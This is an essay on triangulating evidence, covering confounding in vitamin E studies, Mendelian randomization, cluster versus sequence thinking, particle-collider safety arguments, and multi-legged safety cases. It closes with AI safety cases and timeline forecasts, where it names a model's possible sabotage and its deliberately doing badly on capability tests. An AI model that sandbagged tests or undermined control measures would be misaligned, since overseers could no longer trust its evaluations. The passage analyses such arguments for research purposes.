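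Both teams adjusted for other risk factors, such as smoking. Pooling 0.64 and 0.66 in the usual way gives 0.65, with a 95% range of 0.54 to 0.79, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. Both teams still warned that they hadn't proved cause and effect, and that public advice should wait for further research.

Randomized trials then found no benefit from vitamin E. Vivekananthan and colleagues combined seven of them in *Use of antioxidant vitamins for the prevention of cardiovascular disease* (2003). The trials covered 81,788 people and used doses of 50 to 800 units a day, according to *Antioxidant vitamins do not prevent cardiovascular disease* (2003). Barry, in *Do Antioxidants Prevent Heart Disease?*, reports that 9.8% of patients had a bad outcome whether they took vitamin E or a placebo.

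Some researchers suggested that the trials had used the wrong dose or been too short. Davey Smith and Ebrahim, in *Mendelian Randomization*, answer that the earlier studies had found a benefit after only two to five years, and that the trials tested essentially the same supplements for the same period. The participants did differ, since Rimm's team had excluded men with heart disease or diabetes, while Yusuf, Dagenais and colleagues, in *Vitamin E Supplementation and Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients*, enrolled 9,541 people who already had cardiovascular disease or diabetes. But the results were consistent across the trials. The *Updated Cardiovascular Prevention Guideline of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* (2019) reports that a later trial, which gave 14,641 people vitamins E and C for eight years, also found no fall in heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths.

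The most likely explanation is confounding, in which something else influences both the habit under study and the disease. The University of Bristol's *Vitamins not associated with reduced heart disease* (2004) describes a study of 4,000 British women in their sixties. Those with high blood levels of antioxidant vitamins smoked less, exercised more and were less often obese. They were also more likely to have grown up in a house with a bathroom or hot water. Few diet studies record whether participants had these amenities as children, so most can't adjust for them.

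Each of these differences has only a small effect on heart disease, but the effects multiply, so five factors that each lower the risk by 10% together lower it by 41%. In a letter about vitamin C, *Observational versus randomised trial evidence* (2004), Debbie Lawlor and colleagues calculated that the known confounders could together produce an odds ratio of 0.60 between the women with the highest and lowest levels, even if the vitamin did nothing. That figure doesn't apply exactly to the vitamin E studies, which had already adjusted for some of the same factors, but it shows that confounding can produce an apparent benefit of this size.

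In both vitamin E studies, people chose how much of the vitamin to take, and those who took more probably also lived healthier lives. The second study therefore had the same bias as the first, and pooling them gave a more precise estimate that was still wrong.

### What counts as triangulation

Surveyors find a distance they can't measure directly by taking sightings from several places. Sociologists borrowed the word "triangulation" from navigation and map-making in the 1950s, according to Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*. In epidemiology, it means comparing results from approaches whose main biases differ and are unrelated. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, set out five criteria:

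1. The researchers compare at least two approaches, and ideally more, with different and unrelated main sources of bias.
2. All the approaches address the same causal question.
3. The comparison allows for when each approach's exposure happened and how long it lasted.
4. The researchers state the main sources of bias in each approach.
5. Where possible, they also state which way each bias should push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions.

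Lawlor and colleagues use "source of bias" to mean the process that produces the bias. A cohort study and a trial can both be confounded, but the confounding comes from people's habits in the cohort study and from someone interfering with the random allocation in the trial. Because these processes differ, they are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.

Two designs that look very different can share a source of bias. Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme, and some people inherit gene variants that have a similar effect on the same enzyme. Suppose that blocking the enzyme also protects the heart in a way unrelated to cholesterol. A trial of statins and a study of the gene would then both overestimate how much lowering cholesterol protects the heart. Lawlor and colleagues would not count agreement between them as triangulation, though they would accept a study of genes that affect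 cholesterol by another route. They also exclude different statistical methods applied to one dataset, because the same unmeasured confounders would bias all the results.

### How the main designs work and how they err

Lawlor and colleagues used several designs to ask whether breastfeeding lowers a child's later body mass index (BMI), which is weight relative to height.

An ordinary cohort study records what people do, follows them, and compares their outcomes after adjusting for known differences. The remaining confounders determine the direction of its bias. In rich countries, better-off mothers breastfeed more and their children are slimmer for other reasons, so these studies should exaggerate any benefit of breastfeeding. They found a lower BMI in breastfed children, but the difference shrank when researchers adjusted for the mother's BMI, smoking and social position.

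One way to test for confounding is to repeat the analysis in a population where the suspected confounder has a different relationship to the exposure. In five low- and middle-income countries, better-off mothers breastfed no more than others, or breastfed less. Longer breastfeeding was associated with a lower BMI in a British cohort but not in those countries.

Sibling studies compare a breastfed child with a sibling who wasn't breastfed, which removes the effect of everything the siblings share. They tend to understate real effects because they use only pairs with different feeding histories, and a mother's faulty memory can make identical histories look different. Any confounder that differs between siblings also causes more bias than it would in an ordinary cohort study, and that bias can be in either direction. The two sibling studies here were too small to provide much evidence.

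A negative control is an outcome that the exposure can't plausibly affect but that has similar confounders to the outcome being studied. Lawlor and colleagues used whether pigeons or mice had invaded the home. Breastfed children in a British cohort were less likely to be obese at seven. Their homes were less likely to have pigeons, by the same margin, and more likely to have mice. Breastfeeding can't plausibly keep pigeons out of a home, so its link with obesity was probably due to confounding too.

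A randomized trial assigns people to groups by chance, which tends to balance even unknown confounders. It can still be biased if people drop out for reasons connected with the treatment, and it will understate an effect if many participants ignore their instructions. In Belarus, researchers randomly assigned 17,046 mothers to ordinary care or to a programme that promoted breastfeeding. The programme might have encouraged other healthy habits, which would have exaggerated any benefit of breastfeeding. Even so, the two groups of children had the same average BMI at six and a half and at eleven and a half. Apart from the small sibling studies, every design suggested that breastfeeding has no meaningful effect on BMI.

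### Genes as natural experiments

Mendelian randomization uses inherited genetic variants in place of a trial's random assignment. Which variant of a gene a child gets from a parent is a matter of chance, and neither later habits nor illness can change it. If a variant raises a person's level of some substance, and the substance causes a disease, then people with the variant should have more of the disease. Researchers estimate the size of the effect with a ratio:

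effect of the exposure = difference in disease between variants ÷ difference in exposure between variants

Davey Smith and Ebrahim illustrate the advantage with C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation in the blood, in about 3,500 people:

| | Lowest quarter of blood levels | Highest quarter | One genetic variant | The other variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physically inactive | 11.3% | 29.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
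| Current smokers | 7.9% | 15.4% | 11.2% | 9.3% |
| High blood pressure | 45.8% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 53.1% |

People with high levels of the protein differ from others in many ways, but people with different variants of its gene hardly differ, except that one variant goes with 23% less of the protein. High blood pressure is equally common across the variants, which suggests, but only weakly, that the protein doesn't cause it. If the quarters of people with the highest and lowest levels differ about tenfold in the protein, and the protein caused the whole 14-point gap in blood pressure between them, a 23% difference would account for only about 1.6 points. A study of this size could easily miss that, so Mendelian randomization usually needs very large samples.

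The method's main weakness is that a variant may affect the disease by some route other than the exposure, which can bias the result in either direction. Ancestry can also confound the estimate if both the variant and the disease are more common in one part of the population. When a variant has little effect on the exposure, the estimate moves towards zero if the data on exposure and disease come from separate groups of people, and towards the confounded result if they come from the same group.

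### Why opposite biases are useful

Suppose one study finds that a food lowers the risk of a disease by 12%, and another finds 10%. If the first can only overstate the benefit and the second can only understate it, the true figure lies between 10% and 12%, leaving chance aside. If both can only overstate it, the true figure could be anything up to 10%, including zero. The second case applies to the two vitamin E studies.

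Real studies don't have such strict limits, so we can also work with probabilities. Suppose each study has a 30% chance of a serious bias, which always produces a result in the direction of the bias. Otherwise, the study is right 95% of the time. We start with a 50% probability that the food protects people, and two studies support this hypothesis.

| Biases of the two studies | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the food protects |
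|---|---|---|
| The same bias, towards protection | 3.1 | 76% |
| Unrelated biases, both towards protection | 8.3 | 89% |
| Unrelated biases in opposite directions | 55 | 98% |

A single study biased towards finding protection would give a 74% probability that the food protects, so a second study with the same bias adds almost nothing. A second study helps more if its bias towards protection is unrelated to the first, but if the food is useless, each study still has a 33.5% chance of finding protection, compared with only 3.5% for a study biased against finding it.

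Two studies that are both biased against finding protection would be even stronger evidence if they both found it, with a likelihood ratio of 361. But if they both found no protection, the ratio in favour of that conclusion would be only 8.3. With opposite biases, the ratio is 55 whichever answer the studies agree on, so a pair with opposite biases is the safer choice for researchers who don't yet know the answer.

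### Blood pressure and the length of exposure

Another of Lawlor and colleagues' examples concerns how much a lower systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) reduces the risk of coronary heart disease. In 2014, Brian Ference and colleagues had compared three kinds of evidence on the effect of a pressure 10 millimetres of mercury lower:

| Design | Data | Average time at the lower pressure | Expected error | Estimated benefit |
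|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | 25 trials, 109,797 people | 4.6 years | Too large | Smallest |
| Cohort studies | 61 studies, 958,074 people | 13.2 years | Too large | Intermediate |
| Mendelian randomization | 22,223 people with heart disease, 64,762 without | 54.9 years | Little | Largest |

The estimates all agree in direction but differ in size. *Relationship Between Blood Pressure and Incident Cardiovascular Disease* reports that a reduction of this amount lowers the risk by 15% to 20% in trials. The genetic estimate was much larger. Anyone who expected the designs to give the same number would conclude that at least one was wrong.

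Lawlor and colleagues first checked whether bias could explain the differences. The cohort studies hadn't fully adjusted for obesity and height, which should make their estimate too large. The trial estimate should also be too large, because the drugs lower both systolic and diastolic pressure, but the comparison credited the whole benefit to systolic pressure. Further tests of the genetic estimate found little sign of bias. Bias should therefore have made the trial and cohort estimates larger than the genetic one, but they were smaller.

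The length of exposure better explains the order of the results. A drug trial measures the benefit of a few years at a lower blood pressure, while a genetic study measures the benefit of a lifetime at one. Once Lawlor and colleagues took this into account, they judged the three results broadly consistent. They concluded that lower blood pressure prevents heart disease, and prevents more of it the longer the pressure stays low.

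Three estimates can be ordered in only six ways, so a match between size and duration could easily be luck. But Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025) point out in *Evidence triangulation in health research* that cholesterol shows the same pattern. In trials, the effect of lower cholesterol on heart disease is fairly consistently about 40% of the effect in genetic studies.

Differences in duration explained the results less well in a third example, the effect of a mother's blood glucose in pregnancy on her baby's weight. For the same rise in glucose, cohort studies found an extra 115 grams, while a trial and a genetic study each found more than 300. The cohort figure covers about the last 13 weeks of pregnancy, or roughly 9 grams a week. At that rate, the genetic study, which covers the whole pregnancy, should find about 350 grams, but the trial, which covers 11 weeks, should find only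 about 100.

The genetic result fits, but the trial result is about three times too large. Lawlor and colleagues had expected the trial to overestimate the effect. The trial hadn't tracked glucose in the untreated women, so they had to assume that it stayed at its starting level, although it normally rises late in pregnancy. This made the difference in glucose between the groups look too small, and dividing by that difference made the effect look too large. They concluded that the question needed more evidence.

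### Alcohol and dementia

Gutierrez and colleagues apply the method to the claim that light drinking protects against dementia. Cohort studies with 73,330 participants found the lowest risk among people who drank at most about 12.5 grams of alcohol a day. Confounding by income, occupation and health should exaggerate any benefit in these studies. Twin studies remove much of this confounding but are small, and mistakes in recording who drank or had dementia should pull their results towards showing no effect. A Swedish twin study found no significant difference between light drinkers and abstainers, while a Finnish one found the lowest risk among people who drank up to 5 grams a day.

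One genetic study found that the risk of Alzheimer's disease rose steadily with drinking. Another found no effect on the risk, but found that drinking brought the disease on earlier. Neither supports a benefit, though the test for a benefit specific to low doses had little statistical power.

The case for a protective effect therefore depends mostly on the design that is expected to exaggerate it. The designs may also share a bias. If heavy drinkers tend to die before they are old enough to develop dementia, those who survive may be unusually resistant to it, and both cohort and genetic studies will make alcohol look safer than it is. Gutierrez and colleagues accept that different approaches can share an unnoticed bias, and that triangulation may then add no confidence.

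### Objections and attempts to formalise the method

Researchers can test some of their assumptions about the direction of bias. Before comparing two groups of mothers in the glucose example, Lawlor and colleagues checked how income and education related to glucose in each group, and found different patterns. Such checks cover only the confounders that researchers have measured, so some guesswork remains. An assumed direction can still be useful when it is uncertain, provided that researchers acknowledge the uncertainty. In the example with two opposite biases, a one in four chance that the second study's bias favours protection would reduce the likelihood ratio from 55 to 19 and the probability from 98% to 95%.

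A more serious worry is that researchers can choose designs or explanations after seeing the results. Gutierrez and colleagues note that researchers could try several negative controls and report only the one that fits. If each of five controls had a 20% chance of fitting by luck, at least one would fit 67% of the time. Researchers can also just as easily attribute a large estimate to long exposure as to an upward bias. Ference's team proposed duration of exposure as the explanation after seeing the three results.

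The usual reply is to commit to a plan in advance. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* treats triangulation as something to plan before the research starts, with designs that complement one another. The National Academies' *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022) records a workshop for the US Environmental Protection Agency at which Lawlor recommended publishing protocols before the data are available, so that nobody can later drop a study with inconvenient results. This works well for new data but less well for old studies, whose results the researchers may already know.

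Epidemiologists usually combine several results into one conclusion informally. Lawlor and colleagues say that simple pooling would be wrong, because it assumes every study gives an unbiased estimate of the same effect. Sherwood's team could multiply the likelihoods from different lines of evidence about climate sensitivity because all of them concerned one number. Epidemiological studies often measure different effects, such as those of five years of treatment and of a lifetime of lower blood pressure. Gutierrez and colleagues describe quantitative methods as "very much a work in progress", but add that many decisions require only knowing whether something helps or harms.

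Recent proposals mostly make the judgement more orderly without replacing it. *The GALENOS approach to triangulating evidence*, which integrates human and animal studies, says that triangulation is often informal and poorly documented. It describes earlier schemes with up to 12 steps, from planning to reporting, which may include a meeting where the people involved assess all the evidence together. At the 2022 workshop, the epidemiologist Neil Pearce also wanted a clear record of how committees reach decisions, but opposed giving each study a quality score and discarding the low ones. A low-scoring study may be the only one biased in the opposite direction from the others.

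The statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen proposed a more mathematical approach at the same workshop. It analyses one body of data under several sets of causal assumptions at once, and its answer is valid if at least one set is true. Researchers still need a reason to think that at least one set is true, as with Orzack and Sober's condition for agreement among models.

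## Are several modest arguments better than one strong argument?

Epidemiologists have studies to compare, but someone deciding which charity to support, or whether an experiment could destroy the Earth, often has only arguments whose premises nobody can soon test. They could follow Peirce's advice and combine many arguments, like fibres in a cable, or they could instead find the best argument and examine it as closely as possible.

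### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted two ways of making decisions. A sequence thinker builds one model of the decision, makes a best guess at each quantity in it, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a cost estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones.

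In Karnofsky's example, Charity A vaccinates children and Charity B does research that might help people to colonise space. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar, then discounts the estimates for doubts. Karnofsky's hypothetical discounts cut A's estimate by 50% twice, and B's by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, which leaves a quarter of A's estimate and 1/8,000 of B's. B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher than A's, which is easy to reach by counting everyone who might one day live on other planets.

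The cluster thinker treats the calculation as only weak evidence for B. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour A and are less uncertain, so the cluster thinker chooses A. Karnofsky calls this limit on the weight of uncertain perspectives "sandboxing". Under sandboxing, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

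Ordinary probability can give nearly the same result as ignoring the size of a claim, even though ignoring it looks irrational. Suppose that one charity in a thousand is 10 times as good as vaccination, one in 10 million is 100,000 times as good, and the rest achieve nothing. Suppose also that speculative arguments wrongly assign each of these figures to 1% of the worthless charities. An argument for the smaller figure then has a 9% chance of being right, so on average the charity is worth 0.9 times as much as vaccination. An argument for the larger figure has a one in 100,000 chance of being right, so that charity is worth about 1.0 times as much. The two claims deserve similar weight because the better kind of charity is 10,000 times as good but also 10,000 times as rare. If one charity in 100,000 were 100,000 times as good, a charity with the larger claim would be worth about 100 times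 as much as vaccination, and sandboxing would be a serious mistake.

Karnofsky distrusts long sequences partly because a single bad estimate can ruin them. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) had ten steps, and he gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. At 65% each, the whole sequence has a 1.3% chance of holding. If one step really had a one in 100,000 chance, the figure would fall to about two in 10 million. Karnofsky adds that overlooked conditions and overestimated probabilities usually make an unusual action look better than it is.

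Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for the final choice between known options. Sequence thinking is better for producing new ideas, discussing them and understanding a subject deeply, because it makes each assumption explicit and so easier for other people to challenge. Karnofsky even thinks the world needs more of it. Cluster thinkers find it hard to explain how much weight they give each argument, and if they also distrust strange conclusions, they will be slow to accept a strange conclusion that is true. Karnofsky admits resisting several ideas that later seemed extremely important, including some views about global catastrophes, because they first looked like naive chains of logic.

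### Many weak arguments

The mathematician Jonah Sinick, writing as JonahS (2013), made a similar case a year earlier in *Many Weak Arguments vs. One Relatively Strong Argument*. Sinick used to look for one strong argument on each question, such as whether philanthropists should fund work on AI risk, and had to keep changing position as new evidence arrived. People who relied on many weak arguments seemed to have more stable and more accurate views.

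Sinick's main example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises a person's income on average. It has six supports, each open to an objection:

| Argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| Graduates in quantitative subjects earn more | They may have been abler to begin with |
| Well-paid jobs in finance and software need quantitative skills | School mathematics may be enough |
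| A quantitative degree shows employers that a graduate is intelligent | Graduates can show this in other ways |
| Quantitative subjects test students' beliefs more objectively | Connections may matter more than intellect |
| Conventional wisdom supports the claim | It is often wrong, and here it probably rests on the first argument |
| Sinick's friends, who like to dispute conventional wisdom, have not disputed this | They discuss only a few such questions |

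If each of the six objections independently has a 50% chance of defeating its argument, the chance that all six succeed is only 1.6%. Sinick settled on a confidence of about 90% because some of the objections overlap.

The 1.6% is the chance that no argument survives, not the chance that the claim is false. Likelihood ratios give a better estimate of the second. If all six arguments are independent and each has a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio is 11.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 92%. If conventional wisdom and the friends' silence only reflect these graduates' higher earnings, four arguments remain and the probability is 84%. A commenter on the post pointed out that the arguments about graduates' earnings and well-paid jobs also overlap. Counting those two as one lowers the probability to 77%.

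Another commenter replied that weak arguments are easy to invent for a side one already favours, while wanting something to be true doesn't help anyone argue for it rigorously. People also hear more arguments for the views of those around them. Suppose a question has ten arguments on each side, each with a ratio of 1.5, and someone hears eight from one side and two from the other. Multiplying the ratios gives a confidence of 92%, but all twenty arguments would leave it at 50%. The listener should ask how likely these eight arguments were to turn up if the view were false. The commenter proposed comparing only the strongest argument on each side, since a one-sided circle of friends distorts the number of arguments someone hears more than the quality of the best one.

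Sinick accepted much of this, and suggested that the method usually fails because one selection effect drives all the arguments. An investor may like a new company because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, the plan looks good and the staff are impressive. A financial bubble could produce all four. Sinick's test is to examine how each argument would fail. If they would all fail in the same way, they should count as roughly one argument.

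Sinick and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also disagreed about the physicist Roger Penrose's theory of consciousness. Sinick had dismissed the theory, but now gave it a small chance because great physicists are often right. Yudkowsky objected that Penrose is wrong, and that becoming more sympathetic to a wrong conclusion counts against the method that led to it. Sinick later put the probability at roughly 0.5%, and an estimate that low isn't refuted if the theory is false. But Yudkowsky also noted that anyone could produce many weak arguments against Penrose, and a fair use of the method would have to include them.

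One commenter cited the geologists' dispute with Kelvin over the age of the Earth as a victory for many weak arguments. The geologists came closer than Kelvin, but their estimates were still far too low.

### Suspicious convergence

In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible), described a different kind of agreement, which he called "surprising and suspicious convergence". In his example, someone argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a listener says that she cares more about human welfare, the opera lover answers that giving to the opera is best for that too.

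Thermometers should agree because they measure the same temperature, but "best for the arts" and "best for welfare" are separate claims, and the truth of one gives little reason to expect the other. If there are 100 charities and the two standards are unrelated, the same charity comes first on both only 1% of the time. Most standards are weakly related, which raises the chance but usually leaves it low. Fast runners tend to throw further than other people, but the best sprinter is rarely the best discus thrower, because the two events require different training and any of the many slightly slower runners might throw further than the best sprinter.

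Suppose the opera is the best charity for the arts and has a 10% chance of also being the best for welfare. Half of its supporters would say it is best for both whether or not that was true, and the other half would say so only if it was true. Hearing this from a supporter should raise a listener's confidence from 10% to 18%.

Convergence is no cause for suspicion when there are only a few options, when the standards are closely related, or when one option is far ahead of all the others. The best runner over 100 metres, for example, may well be the best over 200. It is also less suspicious to claim that an option is best by one standard and merely good by others. A vegan diet could easily be best for animals and better than most diets for the environment and for health. It would be surprising if it were the best possible diet by all three standards and also tasted best.

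Lewis sees a warning sign when someone adopts a new standard but keeps every old recommendation. Some effective altruists become convinced that the far future matters more than anything else, then conclude that the animal or poverty charity they already supported is the best way to improve it. They may be right, since bias doesn't make an argument unsound. One check is whether people who began by looking for the best way to improve the far future tend to choose the same charity.

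### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues use their formula, which allows for the chance that an argument is unsound, to judge arguments that a disaster is nearly impossible. Suppose that a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possible flaw, so making the report's estimate more precise would hardly change the total.

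Extremely small risk estimates are almost meaningless by themselves, because the argument behind them may be flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on the risks of particle collisions. If the argument for that figure had a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the risk would still be 10⁻¹⁸.

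Ord and colleagues justify their figure of one in a thousand partly with an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Biomedical papers are not much like safety reports in physics, so this is a rough guide. The team also divides soundness into three parts: an adequate theory, a model that applies it adequately, and a correct calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The team classes Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a failure of theory because Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity, though Perry's objection suggests that more of the error came from the model.

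Repeating a calculation protects only against calculation errors, but a second argument based on a different theory can protect against all three kinds of error. In the example above, a second independent argument with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would bring the risk back down to about two in a billion.

The 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, gives a third argument besides those about rapid decay and the survival of dense stars. Cosmic rays would have made similar black holes for billions of years, and charged ones that didn't decay would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. Black holes that don't decay could therefore be dangerous only if they lost their charge quickly, and current physics suggests that they can't. The argument from dense stars matters only if physicists are wrong about both decay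 and loss of charge. Even then, some kinds of black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, so the stars' survival has to rule out only the other kinds.

The arguments about decay and charge both depend on quantum theory near a black hole, so one error could defeat both. The argument from dense stars mostly relies on other evidence. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing and the three are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If an error about decay also defeats the argument about charge half the time, that chance rises 50-fold, to one in 20,000. The safety case is still far stronger than any one argument alone.

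Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the combined argument that the collider was safe had to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the risk must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument that it was that low and called for further analysis.

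One could answer that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. For a disaster to happen, the collider would still have to make black holes that were stable and grew quickly. This is a good reason for a low estimate of the risk when the flaw is a slip in arithmetic, but a weaker one when the flaw is in the theory, because physicists rely on that theory to judge how likely those steps are.

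Experts do overlook flaws. The collider at Brookhaven had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe.

Some critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it. They also apply the formula to their own argument. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the one-in-a-billion estimate should stand, the risk in their example would still be about one in 10 million.

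### Safety cases with two legs

Engineers often justify critical software with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A British defence standard suggested giving such cases two separate lines of argument, or legs. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model to find out how much confidence the second leg adds.

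The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it has to act. One argument for it, the testing leg, is a run of 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. This leg depends on the oracle, the means of deciding whether the system responded correctly. The other argument, the verification leg, is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and it depends on the specification being right. The model pessimistically assumes that a wrong oracle passes every test and a wrong specification lets every program pass.

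In their best example, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5%. (Hooper's rule of multiplying the shortfalls would give 1.4%.) Littlewood and Wright describe this as a case where errors in the specification and the oracle tend to go together, but their figures have the opposite effect. The oracle is right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, and only 38% of the time when it is right. Recalculating with their formula shows how much this matters:

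| Errors in the specification and the oracle | Verification only | Testing only | Both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend not to occur together (published figures) | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Are unrelated | 12% | 13% | 7% |
| Tend to occur together, equally strongly | 12% | 13% | 9% |

One misunderstanding of what the system should do could easily cause errors in both the specification and the oracle, so the bottom row is the most realistic.

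Littlewood and Wright also found cases where a successful second leg lowers confidence. In one, an expert starts 80% confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the proof to the tests lowers it.

The expert in this example believes that only about 1% of programs written to a correct specification are free of faults. A proof against a correct specification would therefore rarely succeed, whereas every program would pass against a wrong one. A successful proof raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, and the clean tests are worthless as evidence. As with the museum's doubtful reference picture, a shared fault better explains the good results.

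The drop depends heavily on the pessimistic assumption. If a wrong specification let only 1% of programs pass, the proof would be about as likely to succeed with a wrong specification as with a correct one, and the drop would disappear. Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the expert's beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether such drops happen in real assessments. But they prove that clean tests can never reduce confidence that a program is perfect, because a perfect program passes every test in the model, and evidence that is certain to appear if a claim is true can't count against that claim.

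If either of two devices can shut down a reactor, the pair is always at least as reliable as the better device. Adding an argument is riskier than adding a device, because its success can change what we believe about the assumptions behind the other argument.

### Layered arguments about AI

Since 2024, researchers have adapted safety cases to the most capable AI systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how the arguments in these cases are commonly divided into inability, control and alignment arguments. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. A control argument is that safeguards would stop it, and an alignment argument is that it wouldn't try. In some safety cases, researchers assume the system is misaligned, so the other arguments have to work without the alignment argument.

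It is difficult to rely on a single type of argument if all its claims must hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of an inability argument about cyberattacks that had this structure, and concluded that it would be very hard to reach the necessary confidence in each claim. With ten independent claims, each would have to be 99.9% certain for the whole argument to be 99% certain. The study suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might do better.

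*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, as a reusable form of argument. How much each layer adds depends on whether it still works when the others fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways of failing, points out that combining techniques with identical weaknesses would give no extra protection.

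Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the AI company's own models, illustrates the difficulty. The report makes four main claims to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 poses little risk of sabotage. Experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them made dangerous goals unlikely. Tests found no such goals. The model wasn't capable enough to undermine those tests. It also had limited ability to reason in hidden ways or to complete long tasks. Monitoring and security provide further protection. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

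These four claims are not independent. The claim that the model couldn't undermine the tests mainly supports the claim that the tests found nothing, so if the first is false, the second is in doubt too. The model could also have deliberately done badly on tests of its abilities, which would make both claims about its limits look better supported than they are. Anthropic considers this possibility. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on the same model and found weaknesses in the reasoning in several places. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

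## Does agreement among AI timeline forecasts count as evidence?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when AI will be able to do most human work, so forecasters look for other reasons to trust one, such as agreement between methods. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimated the date of one milestone using three methods and got similar answers. How much confidence this agreement deserved depends on what the methods had in common.

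### The main methods

| Method | What forecasters measure | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | How long people take over tasks that AI can do | What length amounts to full automation |
| Speed-up | How much faster programmers work with AI | What speed-up amounts to full automation |
| Revenue | Sales of the leading AI company | What sales would go with full automation |
| Comparison with the brain | Computing power available for training AI | How much of it human-level AI needs |
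| Base rates | Years of AI research without success | Which past projects are comparable |
| Surveys and forecasting platforms | People's opinions | How far to trust them |

The task-length method uses METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put its doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Ten more doublings would take almost six years at the historical rate but less than four at the 2025 rate.

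The trend is more robust than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A systematic error in those times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the time horizon doubles every four months. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that includes this easier range may exaggerate later growth.

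Base rates usually give much later dates. Suppose we count each year since 1956 as an attempt to build human-level AI, and start with no idea how likely success is. After 70 failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 72 chance of success next year and an even chance by 2097.

In 2023, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla reviewed the AI timeline forecasts of the time for the research group Epoch AI. The different methods didn't agree. Ajeya Cotra's forecast, the leading one based on a comparison with the brain, had a median of 2052. The leading forecast from base rates had a median after 2100, and a team of experienced forecasters gave 2043.

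One step of Cotra's forecast later proved wrong. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra and another forecaster, Tom Davidson, predicted spending and the price of computing well but underestimated algorithmic progress. Both assumed that algorithms become about 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 3.7-fold gain and a 243-fold gain, respectively. Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition system.

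### Three methods and a fourth check

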